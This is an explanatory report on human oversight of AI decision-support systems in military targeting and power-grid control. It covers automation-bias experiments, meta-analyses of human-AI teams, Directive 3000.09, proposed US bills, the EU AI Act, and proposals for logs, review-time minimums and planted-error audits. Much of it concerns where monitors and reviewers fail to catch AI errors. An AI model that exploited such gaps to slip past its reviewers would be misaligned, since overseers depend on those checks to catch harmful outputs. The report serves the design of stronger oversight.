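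The amount of human review a system needs depends on how well it separates its weak answers from its strong ones, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy can miss a difference in workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To bring both up to 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Over 10,000 cases, that is 960 more reviews, or 160 hours at ten minutes each.

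The 30 errors left in the first example are harder to deal with, because the program gave them high confidence scores. Staff who learn that the program sends them the difficult cases may examine the others less closely. The program can also give a high confidence score to an unfamiliar type of ship, so abstention works best with a separate check for cases unlike the training data.

### Showing the source, the date and contrary evidence

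A system can show the source and date of the data behind a score, along with any evidence that contradicts the score. These details give the person a specific reason to check. The case for showing them is strong in principle, because an old label was central to the Minab strike. However, commanders there reportedly bypassed warnings about old records.

The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the false instructions even though gauges on the same screen contradicted them. People may fail to look at contrary evidence, look at it without taking it in, or decide that it matters less than the advice. Moving the evidence closer to the score mainly helps people who would otherwise not look at it.

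Direct tests of this design are scarce. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which links to sources affected users' trust and encouraged them to check claims, but it gives no error rates. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people examine the assumptions behind an AI's plan for a writing task, which reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load. Participants rated a "what if" exercise as more helpful, but it worked less consistently, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between designs.

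When Israeli personnel judged proposed strikes, their approval differed depending on whether the intelligence came from AI or humans. More detail closed this gap, but that does not show that they caught more errors.

Requiring an action is probably safer than displaying a date and hoping someone reads it. For example, the software could keep the approval button locked until the officer opens the latest image of the site. US forces struck 342 targets a day in Iran, so at two minutes per target, this check would take about 11 hours of staff time a day. The check would still fail if the officer opened the image and saw only what the label had suggested.

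### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27). Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

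How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. For identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

A short calculation explains why. Let a be the AI's accuracy, R the share of its errors that the person corrects, and S the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair beats the AI alone only if

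(1 − a) × R > a × S.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes 5 per cent of an AI's correct answers. If the AI is 73 per cent accurate, the reviewer must correct more than 13.5 per cent of its errors to improve on its accuracy. At 95 per cent accuracy, the reviewer must correct more than 95 per cent of errors, and at 96 per cent even correcting every error would not be enough. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore have to overrule correct advice much less often.

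*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think that newer systems had ended the losses. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent range −0.52 to −0.18).

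The old finding therefore holds on average, but results vary widely between experiments. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both results are correlations, which the researchers treat as hypotheses to test. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably includes few that used the strongest models of late 2026.

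Conversation with a machine may be an exception. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time and the language model GPT-4o alone 71 per cent, but people who could talk with GPT-4o did better than either. People also gained from working with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not carry over to current ones, which make fewer errors for people to correct.

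Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people working alone. A risk score on a screen is much closer to this one-way advice than to a conversation. Letting an officer question the system might help, but the evidence comes from examination questions with known answers, and a language model's defence of an outdated target record can be as fluent as its defence of a current one.

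These averages do not settle whether to remove the person from the decision. Where law or policy reserves a decision for people, the relevant test is whether they decide better with the software than without it, and most of the evidence indicates that they do. Comparing their assisted decisions with those of the AI alone shows how much accuracy an organisation may be giving up to keep a person in charge.

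### Second reviewers, accountability, test errors and training

In a follow-up experiment that Skitka ran with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, adding a second person made no significant difference to either type of error measured. On average, participants missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54 per cent of its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time. But these pairs shared a screen and an aid, and the "co-pilot" was also doing multiplication problems. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a second reviewer who has separate evidence and answers before hearing the first reviewer's view.

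Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, which means these students still followed 43 per cent of the false instructions. The training did not affect omission errors. A warning about bad advice gives people something to do when advice appears, but avoiding omission errors takes constant attention while the aid is silent.

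Accountability seems to make people check a machine's advice only if they feel it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, and the finding does not show that an organisation can create the feeling by requiring a signature or threatening punishment.

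Inserting known errors into real work should keep people alert by making failures less rare. If a system made five real errors in 1,000 recommendations, 20 inserted ones would raise the error rate that staff saw from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers indirect support. Several users of AI coding agents said that they checked later tasks more carefully after learning of a failure, and their behaviour also suggested that visible failures interrupted routine acceptance. Supervisors could also count how many of the inserted errors staff caught. However, a false target could reach a real weapon, so the software would have to block every test case automatically. Staff might also begin to reject more good advice.

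None of the experiments in this section tested targeting officers or grid operators. Most used students or online volunteers, and airline pilots come closest to control-room staff. Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing and concluded that an interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. This comparison and their comparison of Patriot and Aegis are case studies, so they cannot show how many errors a better interface would prevent.

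## Rules that reserve decisions for people

Laws and policies on AI often require that a person be able to approve, supervise or stop a system, but hardly any require evidence that the person catches its mistakes. The main military texts are a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a Political Declaration launched by the United States in 2023, a draft from United Nations talks and the law of armed conflict. The main texts for infrastructure are the European Union's AI Act and December 2025 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners.

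| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Defense Department | "Appropriate" human judgement over the use of force | Separate software that recommends targets |
| Political Declaration | Nobody in law; endorsing states make a political promise | Training that reduces automation bias | Any test of whether the training works |
| UN draft | Nobody yet | Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons | Software that leaves the attack to a person |
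| Article 57, Additional Protocol I | States that joined the treaty, and others through customary law | Everything feasible to verify a target | A minimum time or amount of evidence |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | Overseers who can understand, override and stop a system | Military AI, and any measure of how well overseers perform |
| CISA-led guidance | Nobody | Human responsibility for safety, and fail-safes | Enforcement |

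### Does Directive 3000.09 cover targeting software?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, and most need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement if the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack by missiles or other equipment are exempt, which seems to include Patriot in automatic mode.

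Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, officials have neglected this software because they assume it preserves human judgement, when it actually narrows the choices before a person sees them. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, based on reports of Israeli targeting in Gaza.

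The directive is slightly broader than this criticism suggests. It covers "semi-autonomous" weapon systems, including those that point out possible targets to an operator who then decides which to attack. But it applies only to weapon systems, and it is hard to call Maven a weapon when it sends ranked lists to officers who then choose a unit and a missile. Even if Pentagon lawyers classified Maven as a weapon system, it would count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review, so the gap remains.

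The directive contains rules that are useful in practice. A weapon's display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. That rule addresses the 2003 Patriot accident in which an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, officials must also verify that somebody is monitoring changes in its data inputs. A similar rule for targeting software would assign somebody to track how old the target records are.

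The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to issue guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. The word "materially" should keep weather forecasts and maps out of the review. The bill would define which systems the guidelines cover, but it would leave the Pentagon to decide what a reviewer must be able to do.

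The Senate committee's text is more detailed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and record the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would record failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

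Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills that senators introduced separately. Nearly all rely on human control as a safeguard, but none fully defines it or states how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill contains one of the few measurable standards. It would require proof that AI systems for using force make errors no more often than trained operators. This standard is a useful test of accuracy, but it does not limit total harm. At an error rate of 5 per cent, people would make 2.5 errors on average across 50 targets, while software would make 50 across 1,000.

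The bills also contain exceptions. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* describes a waiver in Slotkin's bill for "extraordinary circumstances". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would allow AI for lethal targeting only if senior Pentagon officials approve it and notify Congress. The anthropologist Roberto González objected that this leaves the decision with officials who already favour such systems. Notification would at least create a record that Congress could question.

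The committees' AI provisions were not law by the autumn. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a later text, dated 8 December. The provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

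### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Anthropic supplied the language model Claude for Maven. According to Responsible Statecraft, the company wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous targeting and spying on Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon cut off the company and labelled it a supply chain risk, and the resulting court battle was still going on in June 2026. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified networks.

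A supplier can set limits in a contract much faster than Congress can pass a law. But the contract binds only the two parties, and a customer with other willing suppliers can go elsewhere. Just Security reports that xAI's model Grok also contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's AI chief linked it to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Anthropic's term on targeting would also have done little about the problems in earlier cases. A ban on fully autonomous targeting does not affect a system in which an officer approves every target, however quickly. The contract could have required a minimum review or a log of refusals, but neither side's reported demands included either. Another Just Security article complains that the dispute produced almost no discussion of how military AI should protect civilians. If the limit is "all lawful purposes",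 that protection depends on what the law requires.

### Verifying a target under the law of war

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. This duty applies to the people who decide on an attack, whatever decision-support software they use.

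The weakness of the legal duty to check targets is that it requires only what is "feasible". Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that as fast, AI-assisted attacks become normal, lawyers will accept less and less checking as reasonable. A commander who decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day creates the time shortage that makes longer checks seem impossible. For a fixed building that poses no immediate danger, the sensible reading is that waiting is feasible, so the duty should apply to the commander's choice of pace as well as to each check.

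Before the strike on the school in Minab, a more specific rule reportedly required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who described the rule and said analysts had repeatedly warned that records were going years without review. If he is right, the rule was clear and easy to check, but nobody enforced it.

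International promises are broader and weaker. Under the Political Declaration, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The aim is sensible, but a state could meet it with a one-hour course. In Skitka's experiment, even training that explained both kinds of error had only a partial effect.

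The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have produced a draft but no treaty. Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the draft refers to automation bias. But the draft deals with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it would have little effect on Lavender and Maven. Separate UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026 had a wider scope. Before those exchanges, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that decision-support systems can weaken the judgement needed to comply with the law, and that states may come to treat a probability as a legal assessment.

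### Rules for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the use, so the same ship-tracking program could be exempt in a naval headquarters and covered in a port authority's office.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. An AI system that monitors water pressure to protect a network is a clear example. GridOptions, the Dutch tool that suggests how to reroute power, is harder to classify. It helps prevent overloads, but operators can run the grid without it, and its first version may not meet the Act's definition of AI. The Act also exempts some systems that only do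 preparatory work for a human assessment, so an advisory tool may fall outside the rules for much the same reason that Maven falls outside Directive 3000.09.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
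- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Other articles require the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, and that rule has exceptions. The Act has no such rule for a program that advises a power-grid control room.

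The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and negotiators for the EU's parliament and governments settled them in May 2026. The amendments move the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Most systems in service before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a utility could use an older tool for years without meeting Article 14.

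*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from CISA and its partners, covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions and warns that staff may lose skills if they depend on AI. It also recommends fail-safes, so that an AI system can fail without disrupting essential operations. Such fail-safes are closer to what FirstEnergy's control room lacked in 2003 than a general right to override is, but operators don't have to follow the guidance.

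### Can people do what oversight clauses ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, because they miss an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. He also argues that oversight clauses make weak systems seem acceptable, because an agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. He proposes requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that any proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve its use.

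In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over it, and the reputation of the system and its makers stays intact. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

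Defenders of human authority argue that someone must be held responsible for a strike or a power cut, and that a machine can't be. Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems much as they do when a ship runs aground. An officer or operator with a recognised right to refuse can also reject a bad recommendation without first proving that the software is faulty.

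Kahn, however, does not think that a person must control every step. She calls the human in the loop a source of false security and gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely, but the pilots remain responsible. This arrangement works for a short, well-understood manoeuvre that engineers have tested many times, but it is a poor model for choosing targets, where the right answer is often unknown even afterwards.

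### The override clause in a control room

The objections and the reply all apply to the clause in Article 14 that lets an overseer ignore, override or reverse the output. Suppose a program covered by the Act recommends a switching plan to a grid operator. The program's grid model still includes a line that disconnected an hour ago, as the Midwest ISO's did in 2003. The operator has two minutes to decide, and the screen does not show when the model last received data. The operator accepts the plan, and part of a city loses power.

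Green's first objection applies because the operator had the right to override the plan but no way of knowing it was wrong. His second applies to the purchase if the utility bought a tool with poor data checks and told its regulator that an operator would approve every plan. Elish's objection applies to the investigation, where investigators might list operator error as the cause because the log shows that the operator approved the plan.

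A clause that lets operators refuse to follow a plan is worth keeping, because without it an operator who suspected a fault might have to follow the plan or face discipline. The clause protects people who refuse, but it is not evidence that the tool is safe.

Responsibility also needs to extend beyond the person who clicks to approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI for target generation. This would prevent everyone from blaming the software, but if that person is a junior reviewer, they would become the scapegoat that Elish describes. The record should also name whoever decided what the threshold would be, how many reviewers there would be and how old the data could be.

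### Turning oversight into checkable requirements

An auditor can assess whether judgement is "meaningful" or "appropriate" only by inspecting the conditions for it, the first of which is time per case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that the benefit of more time levels off at about seven. Part of the evidence comes from a study of drivers in automated cars. Those drivers can see the road, but a reviewer who has to check an old satellite image needs far longer. The officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have met a five-second minimum.

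It would be better to derive the minimum from tests. An agency could use planted errors to measure how long its reviewers need to catch an acceptable share, and limit the number of cases accordingly:

maximum cases per day = reviewers × minutes worked per day / minutes needed per case

If reviewers need 20 minutes per case, 60 of them working eight hours a day can handle 1,440 cases. Woodcock and Dorsey mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing that many at 20 minutes each would require about 333 reviewers working at any one time. An agency without enough reviewers would have to slow down or explain publicly why it had lowered the standard.

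Refusal rates are a second check. If a share e of recommendations is wrong and reviewers refuse a share r of all recommendations, they catch at most r / e of the errors. With a 10 per cent error rate and a 1 per cent refusal rate, reviewers miss at least nine errors in ten. A high refusal rate is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch errors, and a quota would be a mistake because staff could meet it by refusing cases at random. Auditors need a sample of cases with known answers, and they should trace what happened after each refusal. If a superior sends a refused case to one reviewer after another until somebody approves it, the right to refuse has little practical effect.

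Logs make both checks possible. For each decision, they should record:

- the recommendation, the risk score and the threshold at that moment
- the source and date of the main evidence
- any warning, and whether it appeared on the reviewer's screen
- what the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the decision, the reason and any later reversal

The Senate committee's proposed record of target-selection logic covers only part of this list, because it describes what the system did but not what the person saw. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to preserve their written reasoning in readable form. This would help investigators if the written reasoning matches what produced the recommendation, which is hard to verify. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a case like Minab, where the Pentagon had still not released its investigation more than seven months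 after the strike. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy of the logs, because the people whose decisions are under review have a reason to delete them.

The last requirement is a safe default when nobody answers. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to stop or request further instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended. Under the same principle, a recommendation to strike a fixed building would expire unless a person approved it, and an approval would be cancelled if the evidence passed its maximum age before the attack. An expired record would then have been enough to block the strike on the Minab target.

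Rules for missile defence and power shutoffs are harder to write, because doing nothing can also kill people. If an officer at PG&E does not respond to a forecast of dangerous wind, neither leaving the lines on nor turning them off is clearly safe. The rule should name a deputy and a deadline, then state what happens if the deputy does not answer either. Senior managers should choose that default and sign it before the fire season, so that whoever missed the call is not held responsible for it.
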